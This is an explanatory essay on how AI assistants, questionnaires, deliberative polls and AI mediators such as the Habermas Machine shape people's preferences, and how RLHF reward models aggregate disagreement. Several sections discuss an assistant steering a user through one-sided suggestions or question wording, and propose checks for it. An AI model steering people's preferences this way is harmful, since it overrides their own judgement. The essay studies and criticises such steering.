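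An assistant can change someone's view without doing anything wrong. Ana, for example, may be glad of a reminder about her brother's drive. But a list of true and relevant suggestions can still be one-sided. Suppose the assistant guesses that Ana wants help to arrive quickly, and suggests she consider how long her father might lie on the floor, whether he can reach a phone, and how cold the flat gets. She might sensibly accept every suggestion and choose "alert at once" without having thought about his privacy.

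### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Blair and colleagues fit a reward model to the person's reasons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues try to bring the person's answers closer to what the reward model assumes (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*).

Researchers using RLHF usually assume that people comparing two clips prefer the one with the larger total reward. People may instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions come closer to the best available ones. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket may have been a bad decision either way.

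The experiments used a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. In clip A, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B, it makes three moves in the right direction and collects no coins, for a total of −3. Under the Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, someone who compares the clips' totals prefers A 88% of the time.

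But clip A leaves the vehicle 13 moves from its destination. If there are no other coins, the best final score after clip A is 36 (−1 − 13 + 50), compared with 40 after clip B (−3 − 7 + 50). Clip A therefore has a regret of 4 and clip B has none, so someone who compares regret prefers A only about 2% of the time. A system that is wrong about which comparison people make could learn the wrong rewards even from honest answers.

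Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the point values, then tried three ways of influencing how they compared clips. They showed each clip's total reward or regret, trained people to calculate one of these numbers, or changed only the wording of the question. The standard question asked which path people preferred. One alternative asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage people to compare total reward, and another asked which reflected better decision-making, to encourage them to compare regret.

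| Intervention | People per group | Moved answers towards total reward? | Moved answers towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number for each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then use the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then use a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No significant change |

Showing people the numbers is only a proof of concept, because a designer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. The researchers suspect that training towards regret failed in the new game because the calculations tired people out. People's answers were also fairly close to the regret model without training, which left less room for improvement.

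Changing the question could also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places. The researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with, hoping to move their answers towards a third model based on expected outcomes, but the only significant change was towards the regret model.

### Better measurement or a different preference?

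Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say their interventions change how people use their reward function, not the reward function itself. This is a fair description of the delivery game, because the researchers gave participants the point values at the start. They could also check what a system learned against those values. In most conditions, the intervention more often produced reward functions that led to near-optimal driving, but training people to compare totals made the results worse in the original game. For tasks like this, where people already know what matters and need help applying it, the interventions can reasonably be considered better measurement.

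Ana has no point values to apply. A question about immediate outcomes may lead her to think about how fast help arrives, and a question about good decision-making may lead her to think about whether to overrule her father. If she is still deciding how much each concern matters, the wording could affect that decision. Her answers might then fit the intended model very well, but the designer couldn't tell from the fit whether the question had clarified her preference or changed it.

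It would be safer to treat Ana's answers as replies to different questions. A person can say, without contradiction, that winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing and that buying the ticket was a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets for different preference models, because each dataset can contain information that the others lack. Ana's assistant could likewise record both what she thinks about outcomes and what she thinks about overruling her father, without training her to answer as though only one mattered.

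### Checks for steering

A questioner steers people if it leads them to a preference they would not have reached through an equally fair and informative set of questions. A company could look for steering by assigning a few hundred customers at random to different versions of its set-up dialogue.

The simplest check is to change the order. Half the customers could discuss safety before privacy, and the other half privacy before safety, so that everyone has considered both before choosing. If 70% of the first group and 45% of the second choose "alert at once", the order has made a 25-percentage-point difference. The study that the Environmental Law Institute summarised used this kind of check for prices and found a strong effect. A dialogue could pass this check and still be one-sided if both versions left out the same consideration, so the company should vary the suggestions as well.

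Customers could also go through the dialogue with different questioners, such as another language model or a human interviewer. If two language models lead people to the same preference, this is fairly weak evidence against steering, because the models may have learned similar habits from similar data. If people reach different preferences with a human than with a language model, that difference is also hard to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people answered differently when they believed their answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

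The company could test whether the preference lasts by asking the same questions a month later, without reminding people of the earlier conversation. Payne and Schkade held two sessions two weeks apart, but this was not a retest because they asked for prices in one and attitudes in the other. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues repeated questions over several days, but without a dialogue designed to help people reflect.

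A preference that disappears within a month was probably a product of the conversation, but one that lasts may be too. People give reasons throughout a reflective dialogue, and doing so might strengthen a suggested preference, as arguing for a swapped answer did in the choice blindness experiments.

The most informative check is to include people who reflect without the system. One group would use the dialogue, another would spend the same 16 minutes writing about the same examples without suggestions, and a third would answer immediately. Suppose 60% of the dialogue group treat a suggested feature as important afterward, compared with 25% of the writing group and 20% of the third. Reflection alone would then account for about 5 points of the 40-point difference between the first and third groups, and the dialogue for the other 35.

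That gap could still come from useful reminders. To find out, the company could give the writing group a broad written list of considerations, including the ones the system suggests. If the gap closes, it probably came from the information rather than the system's way of presenting it. It would also help to ask half of each group for their answers beforehand, to measure how much people changed. Asking everyone would be a mistake, because a first answer can influence later ones.

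Blair and colleagues report none of these four checks in their two studies. All of their participants used the dialogue, and nobody answered the test questions again later. The checks would also need more people. A company would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share who care about a feature. Without such checks, a company that judged its dialogue only by how well it predicted people's later answers could favour a version that made people more predictable.

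Ana would still go through only one version of the dialogue. Even if that version had passed every check, she might be one of the customers it influenced most. The assistant could at least record which considerations she raised herself and which it suggested, then ask her again about the suggested ones a month later.

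## How does group discussion change what people want?

Ana could also discuss the fall rule with her father and her brother, who would both have to live with it. Her brother might describe the drive at two in the morning. Her father might say that he would rather lie on the floor for ten minutes than have the whole family know he fell. Ana might then change her mind because these are good reasons, or because she doesn't want an argument. Political scientists have spent decades designing discussions that give people reasons to reconsider while keeping social pressure low. Most of these discussions have been between strangers talking about public policy.

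### A poll taken after a weekend of talk

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the Deliberative Poll partly because many people answer ordinary polls without having a view. According to *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting*, large parts of the public have supported or opposed policies that do not exist. A Deliberative Poll is meant to measure what people would think if they were better informed and had a reason to consider the issue.

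The organisers first survey a random sample, as an ordinary poll would. They then bring the sample together, usually for a long weekend, and randomly assign people to small groups with a moderator. Everyone gets briefing material that advisers with opposing views have checked. The groups agree on questions for panels of experts who disagree. At the end, people answer the original questionnaire again in private. Nobody asks the groups for a joint verdict, so participants have less reason to go along with the rest.

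Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a well-documented case, America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States met in Dallas, and all but three stayed to the end. They discussed the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13, and rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions without briefing or discussion.

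On 26 of the proposals, Republicans and Democrats began far apart. At least 15% of each party chose the most extreme rating, at opposite ends of the scale, and most of each party leaned towards that party's end. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two parties' average ratings were significantly closer on 20 of the 26 after the weekend. Some changes were as large as 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious plans for redistribution. The control group hardly changed, so the news that month can't explain the results. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party, by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, according to NORC's *America in One Room*.

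Participants moved to the right on the economy and to the left, on average, in the other four areas, so the parties didn't simply meet in the middle.

### Was it the reading, the thinking or the talking?

A Deliberative Poll combines reading, private thought, expert panels and conversation, so its overall effect doesn't show which part changed people's minds. Fishkin and colleagues cite two earlier studies that tested the parts separately and found that people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

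Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) studied citizens' juries, in which a small group, usually no more than two dozen people, discusses an issue and tries to agree on a recommendation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that jurors' attitudes changed more while they were gathering information and reflecting than during the formal discussions.

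These results may be compatible. Jurors know that they will soon have to discuss what they read, which gives them a reason to study it that someone who receives a leaflet lacks. Also, if people read and reflect first, they will already have responded to the obvious arguments by the time they start talking, so a small change during the discussion would be weak evidence that discussion has little effect.

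A fairer comparison gives everyone the same information and lets only some of them discuss it. *A survey of methods for evaluating mini-publics* describes a jury on PSA screening, a blood test for prostate cancer, whose control group attended the same information session but did not deliberate. The jurors afterwards believed they knew more about the test's advantages and disadvantages than the control group did. This was their own impression, so it could reflect confidence as much as knowledge.

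### Seven minutes with a chatbot before the discussion

Li and colleagues tested private reflection before group discussion with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Everyone read a neutral primer on one policy: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or letting police use live facial recognition. They rated their opinion on a seven-point scale and then did one of three activities for seven minutes. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and keep each reply to two or three sentences. Others answered similar questions in writing, without help. The rest watched an unrelated video. Each group of three then discussed the policy in a text chat.

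| Activity before the discussion | Changed their rating before the discussion | Average change before the discussion | Average change over the whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.42 points | 0.73 points |
| Writing | 23.0% | 0.30 points | 0.76 points |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 points | 0.79 points |

More than one in six people in the video group changed their rating without doing anything relevant, much as people in the kidney study changed some of their answers when they saw the same patients again. The chatbot therefore accounts for only about 13 of the 30 percentage points in the top row. During the discussion, the people who had used the chatbot changed by 0.55 points, compared with 0.70 for the video group. By the end, Li and colleagues detected no difference in how much people in the three conditions had changed overall. Reflection seems to have brought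 forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway, which also makes the citizens' jury finding harder to interpret. The experiment can't show how much the primer mattered, because people read it before giving their first opinion.

The chatbot did improve the discussions. Li and colleagues scored each message on features such as whether the writer gave reasons, respected counterarguments and looked for agreement. "I'm against it" scores low. One high-scoring participant accepted that facial recognition has advantages but argued that police could get them by searching footage afterwards with a warrant. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, which means about 62% of chatbot groups did better than the median video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the writing groups, and writing alone made no detectable difference.

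The same language model that ran the chatbot assigned these scores. This could inflate the gain, because people may pick up phrases from a chatbot and a model may rate its own style of argument highly. Li and colleagues report good agreement with a second model's scores and with human checks of 108 messages. That makes inflation less likely to explain the whole gain, though both models came from Google and 108 messages is a small sample.

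Li and colleagues also take the equal overall change as a sign that the chatbot did not steer people. The average direction of change was also the same in all three conditions, which is reassuring. But pushes in opposite directions would cancel out in an average, and a group discussion followed every conversation with the chatbot, so any early influence had time to fade. An assistant that talked to Ana alone and then saved her answer would record her opinion when the three conditions still differed.

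### A machine that drafts what a group can agree on

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) gave AI a larger role. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Participants never talk to one another directly. A group of about five people goes through these steps:

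1. Each person privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements for the group from these paragraphs.
3. A reward model, like those in RLHF but personalised, predicts how each person would rank the candidates. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predictions to select which statements to show.
4. People rank the statements themselves, and each person writes a critique of the winner.
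5. The machine uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements. People rank these as well, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to write group statements. They trained these mediators and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. However, the mediators were not professionals and had no critique round, so the result is weak evidence of what a skilled mediator could achieve with a second draft.

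In the main experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68% of the time. A further test checked whether they liked it only because they had put more work into it. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. People ranked statements higher when the machine had used the critiques, so the content of the revisions mattered.

### How far the groups converged

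Tessler and colleagues also measured whether people's own positions changed, by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20 points (60 − 40), and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. Since one person changing sides can move a group of five by 40 points, this is roughly one extra person joining the majority in every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

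Exposure to other opinions didn't seem to be enough to increase agreement. When 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, agreement did not change. AI may not have been essential, because an exploratory analysis found similar convergence where a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's.

People can endorse a group statement without changing their minds. Participants reported no change in their view after 60.3% of discussions and a shift toward the group's view after 30.1%. Yet two-thirds of the time they chose the final group statement over their own paragraph as the best expression of their current view. The statement may have expressed their existing view more clearly or included a concern they had left out. Ana's family might all endorse "give Dad a minute to answer, then alert Ana" while still disagreeing about what to do if that option were unavailable.

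To see whether the machine favoured the majority, the researchers used another language model to place each text on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated the weight w in

statement = w × minority position + (1 − w) × majority position

In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its views had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale where the majority's position is +1 and the minority's is −1, this would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28, a little closer to the minority than its share of the group would put it.

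On balance, people moved towards the majority position. The majority gained members in 29 to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20 to 26%, even though fewer people were left to join the majority. The researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved towards the majority. This suggests that repeated exposure to such statements did not cause the shift, but people may also give way when they learn which side is larger, even if the statement treats both sides fairly.

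### The designers' view in 2026

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, reconsider the system without a new experiment. They credit most of its success to the simulated election among candidate statements, because groups endorsed the results less strongly when the researchers removed the election. The system therefore depends heavily on accurate vote predictions. If the reward model misreads people who write in non-standard English, for example, their predicted votes may not match their preferences, just as a confusing ballot can lead voters to choose the wrong candidate. One proposed remedy is to show participants their predicted rankings and let them correct mistakes.

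The 2024 experiments used groups of up to five. People can't easily check whether a statement fairly represents a thousand opinions, and a statement that pleases a thousand people may be bland. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a thousand residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables in clusters of ten. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But a view held by one person at every table might disappear at the first level, even though a hundred residents share it.

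The 2026 assessment also acknowledges that the machine doesn't check facts and relies on people stating their opinions honestly. Someone who learns how it works might exaggerate her views to shift the statement toward them. Nobody knows yet whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. Participants also never meet, so they have little chance to build trust. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, raises a similar concern and argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

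Some developers want to save people even more time by having AI agents deliberate for them. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) ran a public platform where agents wrote opinions from stored notes about their users. Opinions within the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users on the topic. This comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. An agent that relies on old notes will also miss any preference its user would have formed by taking part.

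### When everyone already agrees

Discussion can also make people more extreme. Like-minded people tend to end a discussion further in the direction they already leaned, which is called group polarisation. This can happen even if everyone is honest and reasonable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned about the effects of group polarisation on politics.

Suppose Ana and two cousins all lean towards alerting the relatives at once. Each knows two reasons for alerting and one for asking Ana's father first. Their reasons for alerting are all different, but their reason for asking first is the same. After they share everything, each knows six reasons for alerting and still only one for asking first, and all three will probably feel more certain. If a briefing had added three more reasons for asking first, the count would be six to four.

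Defenders of Deliberative Polls reply that balanced material and moderators prevent this, and America in One Room partly supports them. Participants from opposing parties moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them. But they had briefings, moderators, expert panels, private questionnaires and mixed groups together, so the result can't show how much each contributed.

Having a mix of opinions in each group may matter most. If opinion is evenly split and people are assigned at random, a group of 13 will all be on the same side about once in 4,000 times, while a group of three will be one-sided a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues tried to put people with opposing opinions in every group, but 88 of their 391 groups were still one-sided because too few people held the less popular view. Those groups had worse discussions, and the chatbot did not improve them. Private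 reflection carries a similar risk, since nobody else is there to offer other reasons. People who reflected in writing ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than the video group, though this was one of many effects the researchers tested.

### When is a changed opinion a better one?

According to *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, a change of opinion is good or bad depending on whether it comes from careful thought or from conformity.

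Researchers can test whether people learned anything. *Mammography screening* describes a Danish Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening in which researchers asked 13 factual questions and also checked whether people could form an opinion, whether it was stable and whether it was consistent with their other opinions. Factual questions are a better test than asking people how much they understand. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who reflected in writing rated their understanding of the policy lower than the video group did, probably because trying to explain it showed them what they didn't understand. Learning facts is good evidence that an opinion improved when the original rested on a mistake, such as Ana not knowing that the assistant raises false alarms. It is less helpful if she knows all the facts and has to decide how much her father's privacy matters. Consistency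 is weaker evidence still, as the pricing experiments showed.

Another test is whether the new opinion lasts. Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the Dallas participants again ten months later and found that their policy views had moved much of the way back to where they started. The remaining differences appeared to vanish in comparison with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the reversal doesn't undermine a public consultation, whose purpose is to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. The participants had gone home to a bitter election campaign and their usual sources of news, so the reversal could mean that they forgot good arguments, or that they had been persuaded only while they were in Dallas.

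A year later, shortly before the 2020 election, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to greater political engagement, but part of it could instead reflect who was willing to give up a weekend for politics. An opinion can also last for bad reasons, as in the choice blindness experiments.

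Agreement between separate groups is more informative than agreement within one group, since even the auctions for unpleasant sounds produced agreement within groups. If many groups start from different positions and all move in the same direction, the shift is less likely to be due to a forceful speaker or whichever remark happened to come first.

Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. All its groups discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce less than one such shift across nine questions on average, so at least some of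 the shifts were probably real, although this analysis was exploratory.

The groups were not fully independent because the same machine wrote statements for all of them. A slant in the machine could have moved them all in the same direction. The researchers found no significant relationship between slanted statements and changes in opinion, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest one. A stronger test would give some groups a different mediator or independently written briefings.

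Organisers can also vary the order in which groups hear the evidence. In *Expert hearings in mini-publics*, five groups heard legal and social experts on Saturday and health experts on Sunday, while another five heard them in the opposite order. If the groups finish with similar opinions, that is some evidence against path dependence, where the outcome depends on which considerations people met first. If they finish far apart, they need another way to decide whose conclusion is better, because they all heard the same experts.

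## How should preferences be combined when discussion changes them?

Even when several groups hear the same experts in the same order, people usually still disagree at the end, and someone has to turn their rankings into a decision. Suppose the manager of the building where Ana's father lives is installing the assistant in every flat and can set only one fall rule. The options are to alert the relatives at once (A), ask the resident first (Q) or never alert anybody (N). The residents' families fall into three groups of equal size:

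- The alert group ranks the options A-Q-N. These families want help to come quickly, and they think a slow alert is better than none.
- The ask group ranks them Q-N-A. These families want the resident to decide, and would rather have no alerts than alerts he hasn't agreed to.
- The never group ranks them N-A-Q. These families want the resident left in peace, but if the assistant must do something, they would sooner it rang the family than questioned a man lying on the floor.

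### Why a majority may not have a favourite

Each family has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences go in a circle. The alert and never groups prefer A to Q, so A beats Q by two to one. By the same margin, Q beats N and N beats A. Political scientists call this a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox.

If the manager holds two votes in a row, the order of the votes decides the result. If the first vote is between A and Q, A wins and then loses to N. If it is between Q and N, Q wins and then loses to A. The option left out of the first vote wins. As List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) explain in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, the political scientist William Riker thought that problems like this undermine the meaning of democratic decisions.

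Switching to another voting rule doesn't fully solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions and always produce a consistent group ranking:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.
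- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.

Majority voting meets all four conditions, but it sometimes produces cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Other rules avoid cycles by breaking one of the conditions. Arrow's theorem shows only what is possible, however, and List and colleagues cite several researchers who think that majority cycles are rare in practice.

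One solution is to look for a rule that works for only some sets of rankings. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting works if people's rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line where each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, someone who wants a shared lounge to be 20 degrees will usually prefer 22 to 24.

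To see why this helps, suppose an odd number of people are lined up by favourite temperature, and the person in the middle wants 21 degrees. In a vote between 21 and anything cooler, she votes for 21, and so does everyone whose favourite is at least as warm as hers. Together they are more than half the group, so 21 wins. The same argument works against anything warmer, so 21 beats every other setting. If the group adopts the middle favourite, nobody can get a better result by lying about their own favourite.

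### How the topic of discussion can pick the winner

The families' rankings are not single-peaked. If the options are ordered A, Q, N, the never group doesn't fit, because it prefers A, at the far end, to Q, in the middle. Every other order also fails for one of the groups. But a discussion could make the rankings single-peaked.

Suppose the families spend an evening discussing the trade-off between safety and privacy. A is then the safest rule, N is the most private, and Q is in between. The never group's first choice is the most private rule, so its members now prefer Q to A, and their ranking becomes N-Q-A.

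Suppose they instead discuss how often each rule would disturb the resident. Asking first disturbs him after every suspected fall, alerting disturbs him only when a relative rings to check, and never alerting doesn't disturb him at all. The ask group's first choice is the rule that disturbs him most, so A now seems closer to what its members want than N does, and their ranking becomes Q-A-N.

| | Before discussion | After safety against privacy | After how often he is disturbed |
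|---|---|---|---|
| Alert group | A-Q-N | A-Q-N | A-Q-N |
| Ask group | Q-N-A | Q-N-A | Q-A-N |
| Never group | N-A-Q | N-Q-A | N-A-Q |
| Majority winner | None | Q | A |

Both discussions make the rankings single-peaked and produce a clear winner without changing anyone's first choice. The winners differ because each topic puts a different option in the middle of the line, so the framing determines the winner.

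A third topic could make N win. Suppose the families discuss who has to do something after a fall. Under A it is the relatives, under Q it is the resident, and under N it is nobody. With N in the middle, the alert group would rank the options A-N-Q, and N would beat both of the others.

The manager therefore keeps much of her power even after the circle has gone. If she can choose the topic for the evening, she doesn't need to choose the order of the votes. She could influence the result without meaning to, even with neutral moderators. Discussing all three topics would be fairer, but the families might then have no single line in common, and the circle could come back.

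### Do real discussions bring rankings into line?

List and colleagues looked for this effect in nine Deliberative Polls, where participants ranked three to five options before and after discussion on 13 issues in total. Six of the polls were about electricity in Texas. The others were about the British monarchy, the Australian head of state, and two local questions in New Haven, Connecticut. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most rankings and recorded the share of people whose rankings it fitted. In the fall example, this share rises from two-thirds, the lowest possible for three options without ties, to 100% after either discussion.

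Across the 13 issues, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by an average of 13 points on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention and stayed essentially the same on the three prominent ones. The largest rise, from 52% to 80%, was in New Haven, where 132 people ranked four policies on sharing property-tax revenue between neighbouring towns, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

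This happened even though agreement on first choices fell on nine of the 13 issues. Rather than coming to the same view, people may have come to share an idea of what they disagreed about, which List and colleagues call meta-agreement. People comparing power sources might learn, for example, that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner still but costs more again. They can then place the three in the same order and still disagree about how much to pay for clean air.

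Rankings could also line up because people copy politicians they identify with. The researchers think learning was at least part of the cause. On the issues where they could measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 points among people who knew more facts at the end and by 5 points among those who knew fewer. Better-informed people may differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. An experiment in New Haven gives better evidence that the discussion itself mattered. Half the participants discussed taxes first, and half discussed the local airport first. In both groups, most or all of the change in the tax rankings came around the time they discussed taxes.

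Whether discussion removes majority cycles is less clear. All 13 issues already had a majority winner before the discussion, so there was no cycle at the top to remove. The winner changed on eight issues, the best-fitting line changed on eight, and both changed on six.

The Australian poll closely resembles the fall example. Its options were a president elected by the public, a president appointed by parliament, and keeping the Queen. Before the discussion, the elected president was in the middle of the best-fitting line and was the majority winner. Afterwards, the appointed president was in the middle and won. But first choices had also changed, with the number of participants who ranked the appointed president first rising from 69 to 209 out of 343. The framing of the debate or good arguments might have contributed to this, and before-and-after rankings can't separate the two.

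### What a reward model does with disagreement

When a company trains the assistant with RLHF, the reward model has to combine the families' answers into one set of scores, even though the company never holds a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard training ranks the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives.

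Training a Bradley-Terry model adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average win rate matches its average in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the option with the highest average win rate in the data gets the highest score. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of options is equally likely to come up.

This rule favors options that do reasonably well against all the others. Suppose 60% of families rank the options A-Q-N and 40% rank them Q-N-A.

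| Option | Preferred to A | Preferred to Q | Preferred to N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Q | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| N | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives Q the highest score, although 60% of the families put A first. If the company had left N out of its comparisons, A would have won by 60% to 40%. The rule therefore breaks Arrow's condition about third options. This may be acceptable, because 40% of families put A last and nobody puts Q last. But the company can change the winner by adding an option that almost nobody would choose.

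Families who prefer A also have a reason to lie. If just over a third of them pretend to rank Q last, Q's average falls below 60% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators who understand this could misreport their preferences to influence a model.

The Borda count also doesn't account for how much each person has at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from a mention of the grants, while the other 20% gain 10. The mention produces an average benefit of 1.2 units per user (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of users prefer an answer without it.

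Collecting more comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem. If low-income students gained only 2 units, everyone would give the same answers, but the average would be −0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. But they see an advantage in giving less weight to extreme preferences, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

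### Discussion as hidden context

In the college example, income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, because it affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. Their other examples include the annotator's identity and the day of the week. How people deliberated also fits this definition, because preference datasets don't usually record which considerations someone had just discussed.

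In the original circle, all three options average 50%, so a reward model would give them the same score, as it would if none of the families cared which rule they got.

Suppose that half of the families discuss safety against privacy and the other half discuss how often the resident is disturbed, with the three groups equally represented in each half. After the safety discussion, Q averages 67% and A averages 33%. After the disturbance discussion, Q averages 50% and A averages 67%. When the company pools the answers, Q averages 58% and A averages 50%, so the reward model favours Q. Q wins if more than a third of the families had the safety discussion, and A wins if fewer did. The manager might therefore decide the fall rule by how she allocated families to evenings, and nobody could tell this from the comparisons.

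Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with reward models that predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The range is wide when something outside the data seems to affect people's judgements. They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful chatbot response and others the more harmless one. The share of the variation in scores that depended on the responses themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data. It dropped to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two without marking which was which.

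The range can also make a system more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new method, which judged each answer by the bottom of its range, made this mistake 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower than the standard model's.

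For the fall rule, this method might show that the families' answers varied for some unknown reason, but not that the reason was the evening's topic. Storing the topic and briefing with each answer would be a fairly easy way to fix this, but it still wouldn't show which discussion should count.

### Collecting reasons as well as rankings

Some researchers ask people for more than a choice between options. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trained a chatbot on principles that members of the public wrote. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) asked people which values they considered wiser than others. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to summarise many opinions in a few statements.

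| Method | What people contribute | How it combines their contributions | Can people revise their views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles, and votes on other people's principles | Keeps principles that every opinion group tends to support | They can add principles, but there is no round for reconsidering votes |
| Moral graph | A description of what matters to them, and judgements of which values are wiser | Favours values that people consider wiser than other well-regarded values | They can edit their description until they are satisfied |
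| Generative social choice | Opinions in their own words | Writes a set of statements that represents groups in proportion to their size | The mathematical model treats each person's preferences as fixed |

AI developers are interested in this kind of work. Several researchers on Collective Constitutional AI worked at Anthropic, and Fish and colleagues mention that Meta and OpenAI have also asked the public open-ended questions, such as how far a chatbot should adapt to its user's tastes.

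### Principles that every group supports

In Constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles and trains a model to prefer responses that follow them. Huang and colleagues asked 1,002 US adults to write the principles instead. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

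The researchers used the voting patterns to divide participants into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The cutoff was 0.723, so a statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed, the score would be 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. The larger group was nearly twice the size of the smaller one, so about three-quarters of all participants would support this statement, but it would be excluded.

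*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. This is partly right, because the remaining 27% of a group can still lose every vote. However, the multiplication does protect a minority that is large and distinctive enough to form its own group.

The model trained on the public's principles did about as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Only about half of the ideas in the two lists of principles overlapped, and the public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either model followed its principles.

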